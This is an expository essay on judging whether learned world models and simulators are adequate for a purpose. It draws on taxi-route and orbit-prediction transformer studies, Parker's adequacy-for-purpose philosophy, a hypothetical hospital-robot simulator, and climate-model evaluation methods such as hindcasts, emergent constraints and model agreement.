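Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks that predict a taxi's next turn had learned the street map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on each route's start, destination and sequence of turns ("north, northeast, east"), but never on the map itself. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with random variation to imitate traffic, and a third from random wanderings.

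All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they ranked first were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route network were the shortest possible.

The researchers then used a more demanding test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the same onward routes are possible, so a network that had recovered the map should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers scored the network on this from 0 to 1. They also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with randomly chosen legal ones and checking whether it could still complete a valid route.

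| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with variation | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random wandering | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The first column of results does not distinguish the networks, while the detours separate them completely. Even the third network's share of valid routes fell to 74% when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns, or to 51% when they always chose the legal turn the network ranked lowest.

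They also tried to draw the street map implied by the third network's routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors and drew a map from those. That map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network was far from having recovered the real map.

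Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*, after examining that third network's internal activity. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could read the taxi's position from this activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activity to correspond to a different intersection, one move from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test this way, the network's next turn was correct for the new position in more than half of the trials. The editing result is stronger evidence than reading the position alone, because it shows that the network uses the information.

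The illegal turns had another cause. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so the signal for a wrong intersection can override a weak signal for the right one. This happened mostly when a long ride was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On their account, the network had a good map but sometimes misidentified its current location.

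Their defense does not cover the networks trained on shortest routes. In the one trained without variation, they could read the position to the same standard at only 12.7% of intersections. Their test for knowledge of the streets succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the wandering network. So both networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly, although one had an accurate internal map and the researchers could find hardly any map in the other.

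Diagnosing why the wandering network gives wrong routes would not correct them, but it would help someone using the network as a simulator decide what to do next. Instead of discarding it, she could add long rides to the training data or use the simulator only for short ones.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

A second group of experiments concerned planets. Kepler described their orbits as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

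Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and distance did not appear. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

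This shows that a network can answer one question with near-perfect accuracy and still produce nonsense on a closely related one. It does not show that anything was wrong with the orbit predictions, because the researchers tested how the network adapted to a new task. A developer who only wants to know where a planet will be next month may not care about forces.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier study represented positions. That study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from data which bins were adjacent. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up with one planet and ordinary numerical coordinates, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network was given.

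When the network was given only the last two positions, which is all that Newton's equations need over a short time step, the force could be read from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. When a network was given 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the size and shape of the ellipse could be read with an R² of about 0.998. The first network had learned something like Newton's account, and the second something like Kepler's.

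The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing between the two by prediction error would pick the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues expect that only a network that had learned the forces would predict well in truly unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Unlike Beckmann and colleagues, they read quantities from the networks without editing them, so their evidence that the networks use those quantities is weaker.

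A severe test of which account a network had learned would need a case where the two accounts predict different orbits, such as a second star passing close to the planet. More data on ordinary orbits would not settle the question, because both accounts predict those well.

### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose relying on mathematical proof instead of testing alone. Their approach combines a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

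Such a proof can rule out a collision in every situation the model includes, whereas a simulated car that avoids a collision in 10,000 rollouts might still crash in the next one. But the proof is about the model, so what it guarantees about the world depends on whether the model is right. Let ε be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the model is right in every relevant respect, and let δ be the probability that it is not. The total probability of harm is then at most ε + δ, even if harm is certain whenever the model is wrong. If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the developer can guarantee only that the probability of harm is at most about 1%. Lowering ε to one in a trillion would leave that limit practically unchanged.

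Dalrymple and colleagues recognize the problem and discuss world models that range from learned black boxes to models that human experts have audited. The more of a model people can examine, the more reason they may have to assign it a low δ. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that this will be enough for the most serious physical threats. He argues that nobody has detailed enough models of the relevant biology and human behavior, or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use them.

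For a learned world model, the estimate of δ has to come from evidence already described, such as track records, severe tests and examination of the network's internal activity. The taxi experiments show that an estimate based on next-step accuracy alone could be badly wrong. A developer might prove that a route planner never leaves the road in the shortest-route network's version of Manhattan, where nearly every predicted turn is legal, and still have no guarantee about what the planner will do at the first detour.

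## What does it mean for a simulator to be adequate for a purpose?

The taxi network trained on shortest routes is a good model of Manhattan only if its user will never need to take a detour. In *Model Evaluation*, Wendy Parker (2020) develops a general account of judging models by whether they suit their intended use, which she calls an adequacy-for-purpose view.

Parker thinks it is a mistake to say, as people often do, that observations confirm a model when its output fits them. Most models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, so it makes little sense to try to confirm the whole model. People who believe they have done so may also trust its other results, including ones that the false assumptions have made wrong. She proposes testing the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes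 how climate scientists did something similar when they gave some models less weight in estimates of future warming but not in estimates of some other variables.

### One success and reliable success

Parker gives two definitions of adequacy. Under one, a model is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if using it in that instance achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model is adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often mislead her about other changes in the climate.

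The other definition concerns a type of use. A model is adequate in this sense if certain users, working in a certain way and in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose with it. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center to use it to predict whether the water at particular places on the coast will pass hazardous levels within 48 hours. The model is adequate for this if the forecasters, following their usual procedure in usual conditions (with no power cuts, and a climate like today's), would very probably predict this correctly. The probability required depends on how much is at stake.

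A developer who wants to rely on a simulator before seeing the real outcome needs the second kind of adequacy. One correct forecast shows that the simulator was adequate in that instance, but it is weak evidence that the next forecast will be correct.

For purposes that can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent, Parker speaks of degrees of fitness. If one simulator almost always predicts a robot's failure rate to within five percentage points and another to within one, the second is fitter for predicting failure rates.

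### More than a match with the target

Parker argues that an adequate model has to suit a target, a user, a method, the background circumstances and a goal, all together. She describes these as the dimensions of a problem space, and an adequate model as a solution within it. Philosophers have mostly discussed one of these dimensions, the model's relation to its target.

A model can therefore represent its target well and still fail to serve its purpose. Its equations may be very accurate but too complicated for its users to see the explanation they were looking for. Or a simplification in a computer model may amplify errors that forecasters commonly make in estimating the starting conditions. The same model might work well for forecasters who estimate those conditions differently.

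How a simulator is used matters just as much when the simulator is learned. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a network that predicts a four-legged robot's movements, and measures the network's skill by how much it outperforms a forecast that nothing changes. With 30% of its weights removed, the network kept 90% of its skill one step ahead but only 39% two seconds ahead. The smaller network might therefore suit someone who gives it new sensor readings at every step, but without further training it would be a poor choice for someone who runs it for two seconds on its own predictions.

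Speed and ease of use can also decide whether a model is adequate. Parker discusses a model that researchers built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands through the end of this century. They had to explore many policies within a five-year program, so the model had to run quickly. They also valued being able to explain and change it while working with the people the policies would affect. A more detailed model might have represented the delta better but been too slow for this work.

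### How to assess adequacy

An evaluator can start with how the model was built. A climate model that represents the ocean as a slab with no internal movement cannot show how currents respond to warming, and this is clear without running it. A world model that receives only the latest camera image cannot keep track of a person who has just walked behind a door. This kind of evidence is better at ruling out a learned simulator than at supporting it, because much of what the simulator learned cannot be inferred from its design and training data.

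The most straightforward evidence comes from direct tests, which sample the type of use in question. For the storm-surge model, a direct test would compare a set of real forecasts by the Hurricane Center's staff with the water levels that followed. The result depends on the sample, because if the forecasts came from a quiet season, a forecaster who always predicted safe water levels would also score well.

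Direct tests are often undesirable or impossible. Parker imagines scientists with a model of how radioactive material would spread from a local nuclear reactor. A direct test would require a breach, so they test the model on other materials that have spread in other places. If those places were flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results are only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor. The evaluator has to judge how much each difference between the test and the intended use matters, and Parker admits that this can be very hard.

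*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of 200 papers, warns that a world model can score well in open-loop tests, where its predictions do not affect the actions it receives, and still drift badly once a policy reacts to its output. An open-loop test is therefore an indirect test of a simulator meant for running policies, even when the streets or kitchens are the same.

Evaluators can also test a model's components. In some engineering projects, they set limits in advance, such as requiring one component's output to stay within 5% of observations. These tests are hard to interpret because errors in different components can cancel out.

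Suppose a world model makes a wheeled robot travel 10% too slowly and brake 19% too weakly. Stopping distance is proportional to the squared speed divided by the braking strength. The squared speed and the braking strength are both 0.81 of their true values, so the predicted stopping distance is exactly right. The model is adequate for predicting where the robot stops, even though its speed and braking would both fail a 5% error limit. It is inadequate for predicting when the robot stops, because the predicted stopping time is 11% too long. Correcting only the braking would make the predicted stopping distance 19% too short.

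Parker concludes more generally that an evaluator can't tell how well a component should match observations without a hypothesis about how the model succeeds. The model might keep every error small, or its large errors might reliably offset one another. The method that uses the model can also correct an error, as when weather services adjust model output for known biases. Since a learned simulator seldom has a separate part for braking, engineers usually have to measure quantities such as braking from the output it generates.

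Finally, the evaluator has to combine the evidence, a step Parker calls synthesis. The Rhine researchers checked that their model included the relevant variables and compared its results with those of more complex models. They also checked that it put a key set of lakes on the correct side of the damage thresholds in past years, and that altering the simulated dikes reduced flood damage by plausible amounts. The model passed each check, so they concluded that it was adequate, but they did not explain why these checks together were enough. Parker notes this gap but does not fill it, and suggests that philosophical theories of evidence might help.

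### Objections to the view

One objection is that people often can't find out whether a model is adequate. The philosopher Joel Katzav raised it about climate models, and proposed instead evaluating them by whether their results are real possibilities. He restates the idea in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav 2023), where an outcome is a real possibility if nobody knows that it is false and it is compatible with the basic way things are, so that something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring it about.

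Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, so Katzav's proposal fits within her view. It also illustrates a useful strategy: when researchers can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, they can ask whether it is adequate for an easier one that still interests them. If there is no such purpose, the evidence is poor, but that isn't a flaw in her view.

Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects that the easier purpose, identifying possibilities, understates what models can show. Climate models from as far back as the 1970s predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature well, which should make people more confident in some values than in others. He adds that a list of possibilities doesn't show the limits of what is possible.

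Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, argues that scientists often cannot tell what a climate model's past successes imply about its uncertain predictions, because their main tool for working this out is the models themselves. His argument is strongest where there are no independent outcomes to check the model against. A robotics company that has compared its simulator with thousands of real trips may be justified in claiming more than that an outcome is possible on similar trips.

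Parker also says that accurate description can itself be a purpose, and that evaluators may measure a model's accuracy before they have a particular use in mind. She is answering the objection that her view is too narrow because scientists sometimes just want an accurate description.

Another objection is that the view unfairly faults a highly accurate model when it fails because its user misunderstands it or follows a poor method. Parker replies that such a model is inadequate only for that purpose in that type of use, and that the remedy may be to improve the method. For example, if a badly aimed camera gives a world model misleading starting images, engineers should move the camera before they retrain the model.

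Parker accepts that accurate models are useful for many purposes, but denies that the more accurate model is always the better tool. For an audit, Singh gave 18 copies of the robot simulator further training on data from a conventional physics simulation. All 18 then predicted better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But when he trained walking policies inside the copies and tested the policies in the physics simulation, 13 of the copies produced policies that failed. The audit shows that lower prediction error can accompany worse results for the intended purpose, though it involved only one kind of robot and no physical hardware. It doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, since a perfect simulator would presumably have produced good walkers.

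### When makers do not know the users

A more recent challenge concerns people who make something for others to use. In *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) extend the view to scientific data and argue that whether data are adequate can depend on the user's resources. For example, a rain gauge that loses water in the wind may be good enough for a meteorologist who also has wind records and a reliable formula for correcting the loss.

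In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) argues that adequacy-for-purpose may not be a good tool for evaluation when the people who generate data are separated from the people who use them. Her example comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational analysis of communities of microbes. If the people who produce a dataset do not know what questions others will use it to answer, they cannot test whether it is adequate for answering them.

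Similarly, a company that trains one general-purpose video world model for games, films and robots cannot test it for every use, so it may rely on general measures such as image quality. These can mislead people who want a simulator. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, compared two driving world models and found that the one with better image quality was worse at following the car's actions. *PrimeSim* (2026), which presents a world model intended for simulation, instead checks whether commanded movements happen, whether the scene stays consistent and whether the model runs fast enough to control a robot.

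Wallis's challenge therefore applies to the makers' evaluations, but users can still do their own. Waymo, for example, knew what it wanted from Genie 3 when it adapted the model to driving, and could test the result for that purpose. Such a user may know little about the original training data, so she has less evidence from how the model was built and has to depend more on tests.

Makers could help by publishing the model's errors for different objects, actions and lengths of rollout. Parker allows this kind of evaluation, which isn't tied to a particular use. It would not fully answer the challenge, because a maker who doesn't know that hospitals will use the model may never measure how it handles glass doors.

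### One simulator, four purposes

Imagine a company whose robots carry medicine and linen along hospital corridors. It has trained a world model on video from past trips, and it is considering replacing the robots' current policy, A, with a new one, B.

Its engineers first look for a way B could fail. In one rollout, B does not give way to a bed coming out of an elevator. For this purpose, the simulator only has to produce some situations that could really happen and would make the real robot fail in the same way. It can produce them far too often, and many of the other failures it reports can be false, as long as they are easy to check. The engineers can test a reported failure by staging it with a real robot and an empty bed. If the robot fails again, the simulator was adequate in that instance. To show that it is adequate for this type of use, they would stage failures from many separate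 searches and see whether most searches had found at least one real problem.

Next, the company wants to know whether A or B fails less often. The simulator can get both failure rates wrong and still be adequate for this purpose, as long as the errors don't reverse the order. Bokulich and Parker describe a similar case in rock dating. A scientist who wants to know whether an asteroid impact coincided with the extinction of the dinosaurs can use a dating method that is wrong by several million years, because it shifts both dates equally. Dating each event with a different method could give the wrong answer if the methods have different biases.

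Suppose A fails on 6% of real trips and B on 4%. If B travels closer to the walls, where the simulator is less accurate, the simulator might overstate A's failure rate by 10 percentage points and B's by 13. B would then look worse than A, failing on 17% of simulated trips compared with A's 16%.

The engineers could test the simulator on pairs of earlier policies whose real failure rates they know, including pairs as close in performance and as different in behavior as A and B. A simulator can find real failures and still rank two policies wrongly. If it never generates glass doors, and glass doors cause most of B's failures, the comparison could wrongly favor B even if every failure the simulator finds in A is real.

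To estimate how often B will fail in service, the simulator has to get the failure rate itself right, not just the ranking of the policies. It must generate each kind of situation about as often as it really occurs, and also predict what happens in each. Suppose 10% of real trips pass through crowded corridors, where B fails 22% of the time, and B fails on 2% of the others. Its overall rate is 0.10 × 22% + 0.90 × 2% = 4%. If the simulator makes 30% of trips crowded but predicts each kind of trip perfectly, its estimate is 0.30 × 22% + 0.70 × 2% = 8%. If A fails on 33% of crowded trips and 3% of others, the same mistake doubles its rate too, from 6% to 12%, so the simulator still ranks the policies correctly.

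Similarly, Singh found that the robot simulator's estimates of its own errors were better at ranking the errors than at predicting their size. The estimates, based on the disagreement among several predictions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual errors at 100 steps, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for well-calibrated estimates.

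Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for world models, and the highest requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes. The hospital company would also need to compare the simulated and real failure rates. It would need about 1,500 randomly chosen real trips to measure a 4% failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. It would have to make this comparison for several earlier policies before it could trust the simulator's estimate for a new one. It should also compare the rates separately for crowded and quiet corridors, in case errors in the two cancel out in the total.

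Even an accurate failure rate would not rule out a rare catastrophe. Suppose the company wants to show that B will crush a patient against a wall less than once in a million trips. An estimate of the overall failure rate that is accurate to within 0.1 percentage points would be excellent for most purposes, but it could still be off by 1,000 failures per million trips. For this purpose, the simulator must be very likely to reveal any kind of accident that would push the rate of crushed patients above the limit, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

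A direct test would take about three million real trips without such an accident, which would leave the company with little need for the simulator. Engineers can instead list the ways a robot might crush someone, recreate each with a crash-test dummy, and check that the simulator produces the same collision. These indirect tests could support the narrower claim that B avoids the listed accidents in the conditions tested, but they would provide little evidence about accidents missing from the list. Katzav's easier purpose would not help either, because showing that some outcomes are possible does not rule out others.

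Katzav gives a real example of how a simulation can miss a catastrophe. Climate models from around 2010 could simulate a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents in this century only when given about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what caused past collapses. A run with a realistic amount of fresh water and no collapse was therefore poor evidence that the currents were safe. Katzav also distinguishes events that are known to be rare, such as supervolcanic eruptions, from events too poorly understood to be given a probability. Even if no patient is hurt in ten million rollouts, the company still has to show that the accident is known to be rare, rather than poorly understood, and that the simulator would have produced it if B were dangerous.

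## How do climate scientists judge models they cannot fully test?

Climate scientists have long had the hospital company's problem on a larger scale. People have to decide what to do about warming long before anyone can check a prediction of how warm the world will be in 2090. Modelers need to predict the averages and extremes of the weather over several decades, not the weather on a particular day in 2090, which chaos in the atmosphere makes impossible to predict. Those averages and extremes depend on how much carbon dioxide people emit, so modelers make projections, which are predictions that assume a particular path of emissions.

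In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, concluded that 2081–2100 would very likely be 0.2 to 1.0°C warmer than 1995–2014 if emissions followed a low path, and 2.4 to 4.8°C warmer if they followed a high one. The world will follow at most one of these paths. According to IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time*, researchers published seven new paths in April 2026 for the next assessment, and now consider the old high-emissions paths implausible. If they are right, nobody will be able to check simulations of those old paths against observed temperatures, because the world will not follow them.

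### A good fit is not a proof

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can show that a model of a natural system is true. Many of their examples were groundwater models, which US agencies wanted to use to judge a site for nuclear waste.

Part of their argument is pure logic. A correct model would match the observations, but a match doesn't show that the model is correct, because a different model might match them too. Similarly, suppose a scientist promises to stay home tomorrow if it rains. A friend who finds her at home can't conclude that it is raining, because she may have stayed in for another reason.

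Groundwater modelers need to know how easily water moves through every block of rock, but they have measurements from only a few places and must infer the rest. They usually calibrate the model by adjusting the unknown values until its output fits the record. Some hydrologists calibrated a model on half of their data and used the other half to "verify" it. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually failed this second test and the hydrologists then adjusted it again, which made the second half of the data part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models against what later happened. None of the models had made accurate predictions, and in several cases the calibration data covered too short a period to show the range of natural conditions.

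The logical point applies to every scientific theory, so it is no special reason to distrust simulations. Oreskes and colleagues accept that matching many varied observations makes a model more probable, which they call confirmation. The groundwater record is small but more troubling, because it suggests that a good fit to the past can be very weak evidence for a model when modelers are free to keep adjusting it until it fits.

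### Physics, hindcasts and tuning

Climate modelers start from the laws of fluid motion and radiation, which will still hold when the air contains more carbon dioxide than anyone has measured. This gives them some reason to expect their models to work in those conditions. But models use different simplified formulas for clouds, and these give different amounts of warming. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, attributes much of the uncertainty in projections to choices like these.

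Better physics in one component of a model may not immediately improve its projections. According to a *Nature* comment excerpted in *Climate simulations* (Palm, 2022), models should converge as they become more realistic, but in the meantime a single improvement can change how sensitive a model is to certain warming processes.

Modelers also run hindcasts, which are simulations of the past. They supply the greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and changes in sunlight since 1850 and compare the simulated climate with the record. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* that hindcasts are not always independent of tuning, the adjustment of uncertain values in the simplified formulas. If modelers chose those values partly to match the warming observed in the twentieth century, the match is weak evidence for the model.

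In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report that current models give similar trends in the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the sunlight the planet absorbs minus the heat it loses to space. The models differ widely, however, in the trends of these two parts. In some, both rise a lot, while in others neither changes much. The researchers suggest that the totals may be similar because modelers tuned them. Comparing only the totals with satellite data would miss this difference, which matters because the models in which both parts rise strongly also tend to warm more in the future.

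### Old projections and ancient climates

Climate scientists can test old projections against later temperatures, because a projection published in 1975 can't have been tuned to the temperatures of 1990. Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

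Some of the others failed because their makers had guessed wrong about emissions, which is no fault of the physics. To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers calculated how much warming each projection gave per unit of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other human influences. They then scaled this to the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square meter:

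implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

On this measure, 14 of the 17 passed. For example, the middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen and colleagues overstated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew about 27% faster than the real forcing. Its warming per unit of forcing was therefore about 21% too high (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

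The correction also showed that some projections had been accurate by luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the delay in warming that the oceans cause, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors roughly canceled, so the projected temperatures were about right. One projection from 1970 matched the temperature record but failed once the researchers accounted for forcing.

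These results are strong evidence that climate models capture the link between greenhouse gases and global temperature. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone who extended the trend would have been wrong. The results are much weaker evidence about other quantities, such as summer rain in Spain. The 17 projections are also not all independent, because three are scenarios from the same 1988 paper. And the models are obsolete, so their record supports the general approach more than any particular model now in use.

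Ancient climates let scientists test models against larger changes than those of the last century. Scientists estimate past temperatures from ice cores, fossil shells and other natural records, then run a model with the greenhouse gases and ice sheets of the time. In 2021, Jiang Zhu and colleagues did this for the last ice age with CESM2, an American model that warms strongly when carbon dioxide rises. The model produced more than 11°C of cooling, well beyond what the natural records indicate, and the researchers concluded that its projections of future warming were probably too high as well. This kind of test is usually more independent of tuning than a hindcast of the last century. But the temperature estimates are less certain than thermometer readings, and a world with ice sheets across North America may not respond to carbon dioxide exactly as today's does.

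### Emergent constraints

An emergent constraint uses something scientists can observe now to narrow the range of the models' predictions. Modeling centers around the world run a common set of simulations for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Its sixth phase, CMIP6, supplied the models for the IPCC's 2021 assessment. Scientists compare the models' transient climate response, which is how much a model has warmed by the time carbon dioxide, rising 1% a year, has doubled. Across the CMIP6 models, it ranges from 1.3 to 3°C.

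Researchers plot each model's response against an observable quantity, such as its simulated warming rate since 1981. If the points lie near a straight line, they find the real warming rate on that line and read off the corresponding response. The margin of error comes from the scatter of the models around the line and from natural variability in the real rate. For warming from 1981 to 2024, Gyuleva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across models and estimated a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.2°C for the response.

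The method needs a physical reason for the relationship, because a researcher who tests hundreds of observable quantities on a few dozen models will find some that correlate with projected warming by chance. Here the reason is that a model with strong feedbacks, which amplify warming, should warm more in both the past and the future. Even a plausible relationship may not hold in newer models. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) examines a constraint based on past temperature variability that was weaker in CMIP6 than in the previous generation, CMIP5. It attributes the weakening to the newer models responding to carbon dioxide in different ways that variability alone does not capture.

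An emergent constraint can also fail if all the models share an error in the observable quantity. In recent decades the eastern tropical Pacific has cooled, which has held down global temperatures, but in most models it warms. If the cooling was a natural fluctuation, the observed global warming trend is misleadingly low. If the models simulate the Pacific incorrectly, the real Earth may not fit the relationship found across the models.

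### When models agree

CMIP produces results from a few dozen models, and people have more confidence in a result that all of them share. Models are usually said to agree on a hypothesis when all their results fall within its range. For example, if every model gives between 2 and 4°C of warming, they agree that warming will exceed 1°C.

By default, the IPCC gives each climate model equal weight, fits a normal distribution to the results and takes the central 90%. To be cautious, it calls this range only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. If the errors are also normally distributed, this allows for a true uncertainty up to about 1.7 times as wide as the spread of the models. On its maps, the IPCC marks places where at least 80% of models agree on the direction of a change and at least 66% show a change larger than natural variability, but it doesn't claim that the marked results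 are probably true.

In 2011, Parker described two conditions under which agreement among climate models would be significant. If at least one model in a group is probably right about a hypothesis, and all of them agree on it, then it is probably true. Agreement should also raise confidence substantially if the models are much more likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is true than when it is false. Parker concluded that climate scientists could not establish either condition for the predictions they were still unsure about. The models all omit some processes and simplify others in similar ways, and when one is inaccurate, another is more likely to be inaccurate too.

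Climate models are not independent of one another. Some centers submit several versions of the same model, most new models are built on old code, and all the modelers learn from the same theories. Parker (2024) cites studies that compared the models' errors in simulating the past and found that the collection may be equivalent to only about a dozen independent models.

Parker also compares the models to a jury. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters on a yes-or-no question are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows. If eleven independent models are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. But if a common flaw lowers each model's chance to 45%, the majority is right only 37% of the time, and adding more such models makes it less reliable. A small shared bias could push each model's chance below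 50% on a close question, such as whether summer rain in a region will increase or decrease.

Parker argues, however, that agreement can itself be evidence about reliability. Twelve independent models that are each right 95% of the time would be unanimous on about 54% of questions, compared with 0.2% if each were right 60% of the time. Frequent unanimity on one type of question is therefore strong evidence that the models' reliability is either very high or very low. Models that were wrong 95% of the time would be unanimous just as often, so scientists need another reason to rule that out. So far, she adds, the strongest agreement has mostly been on questions that scientists could already answer.

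The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has made a more positive case for robustness across models. Climate models share a causal core, the heating effect of greenhouse gases, but differ in how they represent clouds, oceans and much else. They also match many kinds of observation, and separate evidence supports many of their assumptions. Lloyd argues that when varied models with the same core succeed in these ways, their success confirms the core. This is good support for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but it doesn't help much to decide whether doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3°C or 4°C of warming.

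In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier thinks philosophers have blamed the models too much. He considers climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and imagines ten models that all place it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Each model is only 1.5 times as likely to give a value in that range if the true value is in the range as if it is not. If the models were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Dethier divides this by five to allow for shared errors. The remaining ratio of about 12 raises a probability of 50% to about 92%.

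This result depends heavily on the choice to divide by five. Ten exact copies of one model would provide no more evidence than a single copy, so their combined ratio would be 1.5, and the right divisor would be about 38. Dividing by five amounts to treating the ten models as about six independent ones. That seems reasonable for models from different centers, but it would greatly overstate the evidence from ten versions of one model.

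Dethier sees another limit to agreement among models, one that better models would not remove. If every model gives a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also gives one between 1 and 5°C, so the models agree on both ranges. Agreement can therefore favor a range over values outside it, but not over another range that overlaps it. Most current research questions require a choice between overlapping ranges, such as whether the lower limit should be 1.5 or 2°C. To answer them, scientists have to use the distribution of results within the range.

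Climate models sometimes share a large error. Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues (2025), as described in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, report that the Earth's energy imbalance is now almost double what climate models predicted. The likely cause is that the Earth reflects less sunlight than it used to, possibly because of ocean temperature patterns or airborne particles that the models represent badly. Averaging more of the same models would not have revealed the shared error.

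### The hot models

Scientists also compare each generation of models with the one before. Newer models usually have finer grids, more processes and fewer known bugs, so if their projections resemble the old ones, the older models' shortcomings probably didn't matter much. CMIP5 passed this check against the generation before it, but CMIP6 did not.

For decades, scientists had put climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C, and a major review in 2020 again found higher values unlikely. But about 20% of CMIP6 models had a sensitivity of 5°C or more, Hausfather says in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*. These "hot" models included Canada's CanESM5 and Britain's UKESM1.

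The hot models did well on the standard comparisons with past climate, and scientists considered them an improvement on the previous generation. Parker suggests that good overall scores had hidden poor performance in one respect. Researchers then tested how the models' global temperature responds to rising greenhouse gases, the behavior that mattered most for the projections. Many of the hot models did badly on a test that used the global temperature trend from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases rose considerably and other influences on the climate changed little.

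For global surface temperature, the IPCC stopped weighting models equally. It averaged the 90% ranges from three studies that had excluded or down-weighted models on the basis of such tests, then averaged the result with the range from an emulator, a much simpler model with settings consistent with observations. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) lists ancient climates, ocean heat and models of physical processes among the other evidence behind the assessment. With this support, the IPCC called the final ranges "very likely", or at least 90% probable, where its default method would have allowed only "likely".

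It also used constrained projections for ocean warming and sea level, but still weighted models equally for most other quantities because it had no comparable method for them. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* explains that researchers who study local impacts therefore still have to decide which models to use, since a corrected global average doesn't provide daily rainfall for a particular region.

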